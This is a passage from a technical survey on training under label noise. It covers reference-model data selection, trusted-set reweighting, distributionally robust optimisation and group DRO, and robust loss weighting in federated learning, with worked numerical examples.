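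RHO-LOSS saves computation by training its reference model only on the held-out set and never updating it. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, this also gave higher accuracy (88.6%) than updating the reference (86.1%), because the updated version selected more mislabelled examples late in training.

With a fixed reference, however, a mislabelled example can still rank above a hard one. If the current model in the table becomes more confident and gives the wrong label a probability of 0.001, the mislabelled example's reducible loss rises to 3.0, which is higher than the hard example's. In Mindermann and colleagues' tests with 10% noise, RHO-LOSS still gave mislabelled examples low priority, even with a small reference model.

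The largest speed-up was on Clothing-1M, which has over a million clothing photographs with labels taken from the web. Averaged over several network designs, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy, and its final accuracy was about two points higher. But it scores ten candidates for every one it uses, so each step takes about 4.3 times as much computation. Including the computation for the reference model, RHO-LOSS reduced the total by a factor of 2.7. Extra machines can do the scoring in parallel, so training time can fall by a larger factor.

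A trainer with little data can split it in half, train a reference model on each half, and use each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. This way, RHO-LOSS reached 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 in 47 passes, while uniform sampling took 177. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) explains that in single-pass language-model pretraining, both the reference model and the model being trained have to process every candidate text, including those the trainer rejects.

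### When the reference model is weak or wrong

The reference model for Clothing-1M was only 62% accurate and had trained on a tenth of the same noisy data. It could still help separate wrong labels from hard examples, because a model can't predict random labeling mistakes on examples it has never seen. *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights* (2025) compared a reference trained on clean held-out data with one trained on the whole training set. The choice of reference changed RHO-LOSS's accuracy by less than a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise.

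Systematic mistakes are harder to filter out. Suppose annotators label half of all tigers as cheetahs, in the held-out data as well as the training data. The reference model learns to give "cheetah" a probability of about 0.5 on a picture of a tiger, so its loss on that label is 0.69. If the current model gives the label a probability of 0.1, the reducible loss is 1.61, nearly as high as for the hard but correctly labeled example. RHO-LOSS would then make the model learn the annotators' mistake faster.

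The reference model can also lead the trainer to neglect correctly labeled examples from rare classes. Mindermann and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-100 in which 80% of the images came from 20 of the 100 classes. Compared with uniform sampling, ranking by loss selected more images from the rare classes, and RHO-LOSS selected somewhat fewer. The reference model had seen few images of those classes, so it had high losses on them, as it would on wrong labels. Mindermann and colleagues consider selecting fewer of these images desirable when the aim is low average loss, since rare classes seldom come up in testing.

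### Weights learned from a trusted set

A trainer who has a small set of examples with carefully checked labels can use it to choose the weights directly. Mengye Ren and colleagues proposed a simple version in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*. At each step, their method estimates how much slightly increasing each training example's weight would lower the loss on the checked set.

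Let g_i be the gradient of training example i, and v the average gradient on the trusted set. To a first approximation, a small step with weights w_i lowers the trusted-set loss by the step size times the sum of w_i(v · g_i). v · g_i is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. The rule sets each w_i to v · g_i, replaces negative values with zero, and divides each weight by their sum.

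Suppose v = (2, 1) and three training examples have gradients A = (1, 1), B = (−2, 0) and C = (1, −1). Their dot products with v are 3, −4 and 1, so their weights are 0.75, 0 and 0.25. B has the longest gradient, so a rule based on gradient length would give it the most weight, but a step on B would raise the trusted-set loss. A mislabelled example often looks like B because it pulls the model away from the answer that similar, correctly labelled examples support.

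Training takes about three times as long as usual because every step needs extra passes to compute the weights. Ren and colleagues prove that the trusted-set loss never rises and that its gradient approaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and the trusted set fits in one batch.

The table gives their test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The trusted set had 1,000 images when labels were flipped at random and 100 when they were flipped to a single class.

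| Method | Random flips | Flips to one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the trusted set | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Random weights, no trusted set | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

When labels were flipped at random, random weights did almost as well as learned ones, so the trusted set contributed little. Ren and colleagues suspect that random weights help by making it harder to memorise labels. Learned weights had a clear advantage over random ones when all the flipped labels were changed to the same class. Even then, stopping ordinary training early and fine-tuning on the 100 trusted images reached 85.2% accuracy. The method needed very few trusted images. Cutting the set to 15 lowered accuracy by about two points, and using more than 100 didn't improve it.

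Meta-Weight-Net, a later method, trains a tiny neural network to compute each example's weight from its loss, instead of learning a separate weight for each example. The trusted set determines how the weight varies with the loss. When labels are noisy, examples with higher losses mostly get less weight.

The trusted set need not be perfectly clean. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?* (Ghosh and Lan, 2021) replaces the cross-entropy on the trusted set with the mean absolute error, which is 2(1 − p) when the model gives the recorded label probability p. For any prediction, this loss sums to the same constant over all possible labels. Suppose each trusted label is replaced, with probability η, by one drawn evenly from all the classes. The random labels then add only a constant to the expected loss, so the expected gradient is multiplied by 1 − η but keeps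 its direction, and the weights still move the right way on average. The proof doesn't cover systematic mistakes in the trusted set, which can change the gradient's direction.

*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) also works without a clean set. The method compares the model's probability for the recorded label with its highest probability for any label. If the two are equal and high, the method treats the example as easy, and if the model is confident in a different label, it treats the example as hard. Three adjustable numbers, α, β and δ, control the weights of easy, hard and intermediate examples. After each training batch, the method adjusts these numbers with one gradient step on a validation batch, which requires one more forward and backward pass. Moturu and colleagues report better accuracy across many image data sets, especially with heavy noise.

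It is less clear how much LiLAW learns from the validation labels. The three numbers also change the weights in the validation loss, so the method can lower that loss by lowering the weights. Raising α always raises a weight and raising β always lowers one, so the gradient step always pushes α down and β up. The validation labels affect only how fast they move.

### Detecting wrong labels during training

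A hard example and a mislabelled one can have the same loss at the end of training, when a large network has fitted both, but their losses usually differ earlier in training. A common measure is the area under the margin (AUM), which takes the model's raw score for the recorded label, subtracts the highest score for any other label and averages the difference over training. For a hard example with a correct label, the difference over five checks might be −2, −1, 0, 2 and 3, averaging 0.4. For a mislabelled one, it might be −2, −4, −5, −4 and 1, averaging −2.8. Similar examples with correct labels help the network learn the hard example, but they teach it to predict a different label for the mislabelled one until it memorises the wrong label.

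Horváth and colleagues use disagreement between networks instead. They briefly train three small networks and rank the examples by loss in each one, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A mislabelled example might rank at 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, because all three networks give its label a low probability. A sound example near the boundary between classes might rank at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, because small differences in training change which side it falls on. One of their scores is r(1 − r), where r is the mean rank, which gives 0.04 for the mislabelled example and 0.24 for the boundary example. An easy example with a mean rank of 0.04 also scores 0.04, so keeping the highest-scoring examples drops both the suspect examples and the ones already learned.

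They tested this by mislabelling the 25% of CIFAR-10 images with the longest gradients, then using each method to select a quarter of the dataset. Only 0.1% of the images AUM kept had wrong labels, compared with 3.6% for r(1 − r). But AUM kept mostly easy images, and the network trained on them reached 79.7% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for r(1 − r). On clean data, AUM's selection gave accuracy seven points lower than a random quarter did, because AUM had discarded hard examples with correct labels.

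Neither AUM nor r(1 − r) is best in every case. With 40% human labelling errors, AUM reached 76.9% and r(1 − r) reached 66.8%. But on Food-101, a set of food photographs whose labels are often ambiguous, AUM did 4.9 points worse than random selection, while r(1 − r) did 1.3 points worse. If the small networks train long enough to memorise the wrong labels, the selected data can contain a higher proportion of them than the original data.

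### When correcting labels adds errors

The same three networks can be used to flag individual labels. In the test with 25% wrong labels, Horváth and colleagues flagged an image's recorded label if every network gave it a probability below one half. Of the flagged labels, 88% were wrong (the precision), and 80% of all the wrong labels were flagged.

The precision would be lower if fewer labels were wrong. In a set of 50,000 images, these figures mean that about 3.6% of the correct labels were wrongly flagged. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to cleaner data. The last column assumes that relabelling corrects every wrong label it flags and replaces every correct label it flags with a wrong one.

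| Wrong labels at first | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Wrong labels after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 (25%) | 10,000 | 1,364 | 88% | 3,864 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 2,000 | 1,727 | 54% | 2,227 |
| 500 (1%) | 400 | 1,800 | 18% | 1,900 |

If 1% of labels were wrong, relabelling the flagged examples would almost quadruple the number of wrong labels. Networks trained on cleaner data might raise fewer false alarms, but a detector tested on very noisy data could still do more harm than good on a dataset with few errors. Discarding the flagged examples is safer, since a false alarm then removes one example without adding a wrong label, and having people check them is safer still.

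Some methods change labels only partly. One that Ren and colleagues tested mixes the recorded label with the model's own prediction. If the recorded label is "cat" and the model predicts "dog", the target might be 80% cat and 20% dog. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped, this raised accuracy only from 68.0% to 69.7%.

DivideMix treats low-loss examples as clean and replaces the other examples' labels with predictions. In Horváth and colleagues' test with 25% wrong labels, it reached 84.8%, while an unbiased sampler based on how much an example's rank varies between networks reached 84.5%. DivideMix took 4.8 times as long as the sampler.

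### Who controls the trusted data

Whoever supplies the data that a method treats as correct can steer the weights. If someone changes the trusted labels in the two-parameter example so that v becomes (−2, −1), the dot products change sign, so B gets all the weight and A and C get none. The proof that the trusted loss never rises under Ren's method still holds, but that loss is now computed on the altered labels.

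With RHO-LOSS, an attacker could introduce a consistent labeling error into the held-out set. The reference model would learn that error, and matching wrong labels in the training data would look like hard but correctly labeled examples. Detection from training dynamics uses no separate trusted set, but it relies on most training labels being correct. If most pictures of some rare object have the same wrong label, the networks learn that label and the correct labels look suspicious.

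People can check a small trusted set by hand, but each label in it has a lot of influence. With 15 trusted images, two altered labels make up 13% of the set.

The trainer can also use this influence on purpose. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that training the reference model on unbiased data could make RHO-LOSS give every group equal importance, even if the training data are biased towards some groups.

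## Training for the worst-off group

A high average accuracy can hide failure on a small part of the data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a set of bird pictures called Waterbirds by placing waterbirds mostly on water backgrounds and landbirds mostly on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary neural network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, a network that predicted hair colour was right on 94.8% of pictures overall but only 41.1% in its worst group. The smallest group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training pictures.

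The background predicts the bird in most Waterbirds pictures, so a network can do well on average by relying on it. The 56 exceptions carry about 1.2% of the weight in ordinary training, so they do little to push the network towards a better rule. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead minimises the loss under whichever permitted reweighting of the data makes it highest.

### The worst share of losses

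DRO is a game like the one behind AdaBoost. One player, usually called the adversary, chooses weights q for the examples from a permitted set Q, and the trainer chooses model parameters θ. The trainer wants to solve

min over θ of ( max over q in Q of Σ qᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. If Q contained every possible weighting, the adversary would put all the weight on the single worst example. One common restriction is that no example may get more than 1/α times its ordinary weight. SmoothBoost has the same cap, with κ in place of α.

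Under this cap, the adversary does best by spreading the weight evenly over the share α of examples with the highest losses. The objective is then the mean of those losses, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose three of ten examples have losses of 3, 2 and 1, and the other seven each have a loss of 0.1. The average loss is 0.67, but the CVaR at α = 20% is 2.5, the mean of the top two. Online hard example mining, which trains on the k examples with the highest losses in a batch, minimises the CVaR of that batch.

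CVaR can also be written as the minimum over a threshold η of

η + (1/α) · average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0).

In the example, η = 2 gives 2 + 0.1/0.2 = 2.5. This form is convenient because the trainer can adjust η along with the model's parameters, and only examples with losses above η contribute to the gradient.

CVaR protects small groups even if nobody has recorded who belongs to them. If every group makes up at least a share α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average loss over the α share of examples with the highest losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *DORO* to justify CVaR and a related objective, χ²-DRO. χ²-DRO limits the average squared change in the weights instead of capping each weight, so an example's weight keeps growing with its loss above a threshold.

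Wrong labels can take up much of such an objective. With α at 10%, if 5% of the labels are wrong and those examples have the highest losses, half of the examples in the objective are mislabelled. As with SmoothBoost's cap, a share n of wrong labels can take up n/α of the weight, and all of it once n reaches α. Protecting a smaller group requires a smaller α, so fewer wrong labels are enough to fill the objective. To cover the blond men in CelebA, α has to be 0.85% or less, and wrong labels on 1% of the pictures could then take up all the weight.

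Zhai and colleagues saw the effect on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Both DRO methods did worse than ordinary training, on average and in the worst of four demographic groups. Their accuracy jumped up and down while their losses fell steadily, so the optimisation seemed to be working. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples in five rounds, each time training an ordinary model and dropping the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable.

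That doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong, because some defendants are hard to predict. In a more direct test, the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. Ordinary training got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became unstable again and much less accurate.

### Group DRO

If the trainer knows which group each training example belongs to, the adversary can be limited to reweighting whole groups. It then can't pick out mislabelled examples scattered across the data. This is group DRO. For any model, the adversary's best choice is to put all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, so the objective becomes

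min over θ of ( max over groups g of L_g(θ) ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The algorithm moves the weights gradually, since a loss measured on one batch is a noisy estimate.

1. Give each of the m groups the weight q_g = 1/m.
2. Compute each group's loss L_g on the current batch.
3. Multiply each q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η is now a step size, and divide the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model using the gradient of Σ q_g L_g, and return to step 2.

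Step 3 uses the same multiplicative-weights rule as AdaBoost, but applies it to groups instead of single examples. If one group's loss stays at 0.7 and another's at 0.2, with η = 0.01, the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's grows by only 0.5% per step, but it grows 148-fold over 1,000 steps.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges when the loss is convex. The usual argument for such games combines two guarantees. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is well chosen, an adversary using multiplicative weights achieves an average loss over T steps that is at most √(ln m / 2T) below what it would have achieved by always choosing the best single group. Gradient descent gives the trainer a similar guarantee, of order 1/√T, compared with the best fixed parameters. The worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over all T steps therefore exceeds the lowest possible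 value by at most the sum of these two bounds.

With 10,000 steps, the adversary's shortfall is at most 0.008 for four groups and at most 0.019 for 1,000 groups, so the number of groups has little effect on this part of the bound.

The argument doesn't hold for deep networks. Their losses aren't convex, and averaging a network's parameters from different points in training may not give a good network. A large network can also fit every training example, and once the loss is near zero in every group, there is no worst-off group to favour. The theorems on reweighting in the section on neural networks describe the same problem.

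The table shows accuracy on the worst group in the 2019 experiments. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Words like "never" are common in its contradictions, which makes them a misleading shortcut.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, group DRO |
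|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. It helped far more when a strong L2 penalty or early stopping kept the networks from fitting everything, so that they had to fit some examples poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training got only 35.7% of its worst group's *training* pictures right, while group DRO got 97.5%. Average test accuracy fell only slightly, by one to three points with early stopping.

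Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the trainer picks. With C = 1, a group of 56 has 0.134 added to its loss and a group of 3,000 has 0.018 added, so the smaller group gets more weight even when the measured losses are equal.

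### Just Train Twice

Recording a group for every training example is expensive, and trainers may not know which groups matter. *Just Train Twice* (2021) instead infers the neglected examples from a model's errors. It first trains an ordinary model with enough regularisation to keep it from fitting every example, then trains a second model on the same data, giving extra weight to the examples the first one misclassified. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) calls these examples "inferred minority group samples". Unlike AdaBoost, the method reweights only once. It may still need group labels on a much smaller validation set.

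*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compared the worst-group accuracy of several methods. CivilComments is a collection of online comments that the model has to classify as toxic or not.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.0% | 46.9% | 57.2% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.6% | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.1% | 88.4% | 70.0% |

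Just Train Twice came much closer to group DRO than CVaR did, without using group labels in training. But it assumes that the first model's errors come mainly from neglected groups. Suppose someone flipped 10% of the labels in Waterbirds, about 480, and the first model still predicted the true label for each of those images. All 480 would count as errors. If the model also misclassified two thirds of the 56 waterbirds on land, the upweighted set would contain about thirteen mislabeled images for every misclassified waterbird on land.

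With random label noise added to Waterbirds and CelebA, Just Train Twice and CVaR performed much worse than a method that restricts the adversary to simple rules. On a synthetic data set, Just Train Twice gave extra weight mainly to the mislabelled points, and its second model memorised them.

### How a noisy group captures the weights

Group DRO is protected against wrong labels only if they are spread evenly across the groups. Suppose 20% of the labels in one group are flipped at random. The best a model can do there without memorising is to give the true label a probability of 0.8. Its average cross-entropy is then −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. The lowest possible value without memorising is 0.20 at a flip rate of 5% and 0.33 at 10%.

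Once the other groups' losses drop below 0.50, the noisy group always has the highest loss. If the others are at 0.30, then with η = 0.01 the noisy group's weight relative to theirs grows about sevenfold in 1,000 steps and 22,000-fold in 5,000. Training only on the noisy group is a correct way to minimise the group DRO objective, because no model can have a worst-group loss below 0.50. A model that gives the true label a probability of 0.8 everywhere reaches this minimum, with a loss of 0.50 in the noisy group and 0.22 in the clean ones.

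A large network could lower the floor that wrong labels set on a group's training loss by memorising those labels. But the strong regularisation that makes group DRO work in deep networks also makes memorising harder, which helps keep the floor in place.

Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, tested group DRO on data with label noise in one group. They trained a linear classifier on two majority groups of 450 examples each and a minority group of 100, and flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the majority groups. Group DRO trained only on the noisy group. Its worst-group loss on clean test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own method, and its parameters varied much more from run to run. The damage was limited because all three groups followed the same rule, and most of the noisy group's labels still fit it. If the minority had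 followed a different rule, group DRO would have trained on it too, but only until the minority's loss fell to the noisy group's level.

In a similar test on handwritten digits, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 88.8% for their method.

That method, common gradient descent, gives more weight to a group if training on it would lower the losses of all the groups. It multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of the dot product between that group's gradient and the sum of all the groups' gradients. The method of Ren and colleagues makes a similar comparison, but uses a trusted set instead of the other groups. In practice, the researchers rescale the gradients because their lengths vary too much.

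Piratla and colleagues found that their method had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO on Waterbirds (88.9% against 85.0%) and CelebA (90.0% against 86.1%), and about the same on MultiNLI. However, their convergence theorem covers the average group loss, not the worst. The method also gives less weight to a group whose gradient conflicts with the rest, whether the conflict comes from noise or from a real difference in what the model must learn for that group.

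They also compared group DRO with ordinary training on four data sets from WILDS, a collection meant to reflect how data changes in real use. Group DRO did worse in four of five evaluations. On satellite images of land use, its accuracy in the worst region was 30.8%, compared with 32.3% for ordinary training. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Group DRO did much better on CivilComments, at 70.0% compared with 56.0%. Piratla and colleagues think that label quality varies by region in two of the data sets where it did worse, because annotators know some places better than others and countries measure wealth differently. They didn't measure the rates of label error, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

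### Dropping the highest losses

If many of the highest-loss examples are mislabeled, the trainer can discard the examples with the highest loss. DORO, Zhai and colleagues' method, assumes that a fraction ε of the training data comes from an arbitrary outlier distribution and the rest from the clean one. Its objective is the lowest DRO loss achievable by discarding a fraction ε of the data. For each batch, the algorithm ranks the examples by loss, drops the fraction ε with the highest loss, and applies CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest.

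With ε at 5% and α at 10%, DORO drops the ten highest-loss examples from a batch of 200, and its CVaR objective averages the losses of the next 19. If the ten dropped examples were the only mislabelled ones, none remain in that average, whereas they would have made up half of the 20 examples that ordinary CVaR averages. In tests on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, DORO was more accurate and more stable than DRO without trimming.

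However, a neglected group's examples also rank near the top. A batch of 200 Waterbirds pictures contains, on average, two or three waterbirds on land. If the model has learned to rely on the background, these are among the pictures it gets most wrong, and DORO may drop them every time. The objective is then computed on examples that are only moderately hard for the model.

The trainer has to choose ε without knowing the true noise level. Zhai and colleagues' argument requires ε to be at least that level, which favours setting it high, but this risks discarding more examples from small groups. Trimming also leaves in any corrupted example whose loss is just below the cut-off.

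No method can fully avoid this conflict if the corruption can be arbitrary. Suppose an adversary can replace 5% of the data. If a group makes up 5% or less, the adversary can replace all its examples, leaving no information about it in the training data. If a group makes up 8%, the adversary can mislabel five in every eight of its examples, so the majority label is wrong. A group must be more than twice as large as the corrupted fraction ε before most of its labels are certain to be right. Protecting smaller groups requires a further assumption about what the outliers or the groups look like.

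### Restricting the reweighting to simple rules

One such assumption is that real groups have a simple description and random mistakes don't. "Waterbirds on land" is a simple description, but no short rule picks out 240 randomly flipped labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, CVaR can select a set in which half are wrong, whereas a rule based only on the background selects a set in which about 5% are wrong, the same as in the full data.

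In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) use a second neural network as the adversary. This network takes an example and its label and outputs a score f, and the example's weight is proportional to e^f. A penalty on uneven weights keeps the adversary from concentrating on a few examples. The two networks take gradient steps at the same time, the model to lower the weighted loss and the adversary to raise it.

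They tested it on BiasedSST, a set of film-review sentences in which the word "So," at the start goes with positive labels in about 95% of the data. When they replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones, the average accuracy of the loss-based DRO methods fell from around 85% to 65%, while the network-based version lost about five points. Only about 5% of the labels were wrong if the random ones were spread evenly over the two classes. With half the labels randomised, every method fell to chance. The researchers averaged over five runs but used only one setting for each method, so better tuning might have changed the sizes of these drops.

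A large enough neural adversary could learn to imitate the loss-based weights and lose its resistance to noise. Michel and colleagues suspect that updating the adversary and the model simultaneously prevents this. In a small test problem, they found that worst-group accuracy fell as the adversary took more steps for each step of the model, and fell further with larger adversaries. If they are right, the method works partly because the adversary never finds the worst reweighting it could represent.

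*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* directly limits the complexity of the adversary that weights the examples. The adversary is either a linear layer with a penalty on its size or a small network with a limit on how much information can pass through it. For each example, it takes the model's internal features and the recorded label and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. It is trained to raise the weights of examples whose losses are above a threshold and lower the others.

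Without added noise, the limited-information version reached worst-group accuracies of 86.3% on Waterbirds and 80.9% on CelebA, about the same as Just Train Twice. Its advantage appeared when labels were noisy. The examples it weighted most heavily also included a higher share from true minority groups than CVaR's did. Relaxing the restriction made its choices much like CVaR's.

The paper's theory assumes that the test data differ from the training data only in the proportions of groups with simple descriptions. The quantity γ measures how complex the adversary's rules can be. For n examples and a bounded loss with bounded slope, the error in estimating the worst-case loss is of order √((γ + c)/n), where c grows with the number of parameters in the model. For strictly convex losses and a class of rules whose complexity is proportional to γ, a repeated game like the one for group DRO converges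 at a rate of √(γ ln n / T), where T is the number of steps. Training against simpler rules therefore takes fewer examples and fewer steps.

The paper acknowledges that these bounds don't show that the resulting model is good. Mislabelled examples can still dominate the worst case if a permitted rule can separate them from the rest. Systematic mistakes often have simple descriptions, such as "portraits labelled by the second contractor", if the model's features reveal who did the labelling, or "looks like a tiger but has the label cheetah". The adversary has access to both the features and the label, so only a strong enough penalty stops it from using the second rule. Restricting the adversary therefore helps with scattered mistakes, but not when one whole group has noisy labels, as in Piratla's experiment.

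### Guarantees under adversarial contamination

Two recent papers prove results for training data whose corruption needn't be random. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) let an adversary inspect all the clean training examples and replace any share ε of them, up to one half. The trained model must do well on test data that differ from the clean distribution. They treat the corrupted training data and the change in distribution at test time as separate problems, and argue that CVaR and similar objectives are a poor basis for combining the two because they magnify the influence of extreme examples.

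The permitted set contains every distribution within a Wasserstein-1 distance ρ of the clean one, meaning every distribution that can be reached by moving the clean data points an average distance of at most ρ. For a model that depends on a weighted sum w·x of the input features, with a convex loss of bounded slope, the worst case over this set equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of w, so the adversary's reweighting no longer appears in the problem.

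The algorithm then uses robust mean estimation to estimate an average over the clean examples when some have been replaced. In a well-behaved data set, removing any small share of the points barely changes the mean. Outliers that shift the mean a long way must also increase the data's spread in some direction, and the estimator can find that direction and reduce their influence. It uses the spread of the inputs, scaled by the slopes of their losses, rather than ranking the examples by loss.

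If the inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction and the loss has a slope of at most ζ, the method's objective is within a constant times ‖w*‖σζ√ε of the optimum, where w* is the best solution and ε is the fraction of corrupted examples. Reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% halves this bound. Ignoring logarithms, the number of examples needed is proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of features. With 100 features and 1% corruption, that is on the order of 10,000 examples.

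The guarantee covers models such as logistic regression, but not deep networks. It also protects against small changes to the inputs, not against a test set full of waterbirds on land, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between ignoring outliers and protecting small groups.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies training with known groups, arbitrary label noise and a nonconvex loss. The model is a single neuron, which applies a function such as ReLU to a weighted sum w·x, and the loss is the squared error. The paper assumes that the inputs in every group rarely take extreme values and that they vary enough in all directions, even among the inputs that clearly activate the neuron.

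Let OPT be the worst-group loss of the best neuron, w*. With a number of examples per group that grows like d/δ², up to logarithms, their algorithm finds a neuron ŵ for which

‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C · OPT + δ,

where C is a constant above 1 that doesn't depend on the number of features or groups. A similar bound, with a different constant, holds for the loss under the group weights that are worst for w*. Even with only one group, no polynomial-time algorithm is known to bring C down to 1, and hardness results suggest that none exists.

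OPT includes the noise, so one noisy group can weaken the theorem's guarantee for clean groups. Suppose most groups have perfect labels and one has labels so noisy that even the best neuron has a squared error of 0.16 there. The theorem still rules out arbitrarily bad results, but it allows ŵ to be wrong by a multiple of 0.16 in the clean groups as well.

Trainers of deep networks still decide mostly by experiment how strongly to favour the worst group. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) describes the usual practice as training a model for each candidate setting and keeping the one with the lowest worst-group loss on validation data. The paper's method instead learns the setting during training, and it can learn a predictor of missing group labels in the same way. But both approaches try to minimise the worst group's validation loss. If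 that group's validation labels are as noisy as its training labels, its validation loss has the same floor as its training loss, 0.50 at a 20% flip rate, and the setting that scores best may be the one that gives the noisy group the most weight.

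## Contributors who gain influence by raising measured error

In Piratla's experiment, group DRO concentrated its weight on one group because a fifth of that group's labels were accidentally wrong. Someone who wants to control a model can try to cause this deliberately. If training gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, anyone who supplies data or feedback gains influence by making the model fail on what they supply.

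How contributors raise measured error depends on who measures it. If the trainer relies on losses that contributors report, a contributor can simply lie. If the trainer computes the losses, the contributor has to supply data that the model gets wrong. That takes more effort, and the trainer can at least inspect the data.

### Loss weighting in federated training

In federated training, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some clients. Each of them trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the change it would make to the parameters. The server averages the updates and starts the next round. The resulting model can work well for most clients but badly for those with unusual data.

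Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) proposed q-fair weighting in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* to make accuracy more even across clients. Ordinary federated training minimises the average of the clients' losses F, while q-fair training minimises the average of F^(q+1)/(q+1). The gradient of this term is F^q times the gradient of F, so each client's update is weighted by its loss to the power q. Setting q to 0 gives ordinary training. If q is very large, the client with the highest loss dominates, much as the worst group does in group DRO. In their experiments, q-fair weighting cut the variance in accuracy between clients by 45% on average, while average accuracy stayed the same.

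When q is 1, a client with ten times the loss of another gets ten times the weight. Suppose ten clients each have a loss of 0.5 and an eleventh claims a loss of 5. The eleventh gets 9% of the total weight if q is 0, 50% if q is 1 and 91% if q is 2.

*Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes fairness across devices and robustness to poisoning as competing constraints when clients' data differ. It addresses this by personalising the model for each client, so a client with unusual data depends less on its influence over the shared model.

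### Why the server can't tell a high loss from a lie

In some versions of q-fair training, each client multiplies its update by F^q and sends only the product. This avoids a separate loss report, which could reveal something about the client's data. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, point out that it also hides where the size of a message came from. If Δ is the client's update, then for any positive number λ,

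(λF)^q · (λ^(−q) Δ) = F^q Δ.

When q is 1, a loss of 4 and an update of length 1 produce the same message as a loss of 1 and an update of length 4. A large message may therefore come from an honest client that the model serves badly or from a malicious one that scaled up its update. A filter that discards the largest messages will often exclude the clients that q-fair weighting is meant to help. Asking for the loss separately wouldn't let the server tell the two apart, because it can't check the answer without access to the data.

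FUSE therefore tests the direction of each message as well as its size. The server keeps a small set of trusted examples and computes the update that each class would produce on its own. If the examples in each class look much the same at every client, an honest client's update is roughly a mixture of these class updates, in proportion to how much of each class its data contains. The mixture coefficients can't be negative, and they add up to 1 in ordinary training and F^q in q-fair training.

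For each message, FUSE finds the non-negative coefficients that reproduce it most closely. FUSE then applies two tests and limits the total number of rejections.

1. The scale test rejects messages whose coefficients add up to more than 2.5 times the median.
2. The mixture test ranks the remaining messages by how much of their squared length no non-negative mixture can reproduce. It rejects the worst ones until the limit is reached.

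Suppose there are two classes, the cat update is (1, 0), the dog update is (0, 1), and q is 1. An honest client with 70% cats, 30% dogs and a loss of 2 sends (1.4, 0.6). If the median sum is also 2, the tests give these results:

| Message | Sum of coefficients | Part no mixture can reproduce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.4, 0.6), honest | 2 | 0% | Passes |
| (14, 6), scaled up tenfold | 20 | 0% | Fails the scale test |
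| (−1.4, −0.6), reversed | 0 | 100% | Ranks worst in the mixture test |
| (2, 0), malicious | 2 | 0% | Passes |

The last message passes because an honest client whose examples are all cats could have sent it. Sun and colleagues prove that FUSE removes all the malicious messages and no others if the server knows how many there are and each stands out clearly enough on one of the two tests. The theorem doesn't cover a message that looks normal on both.

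### How well the two tests work

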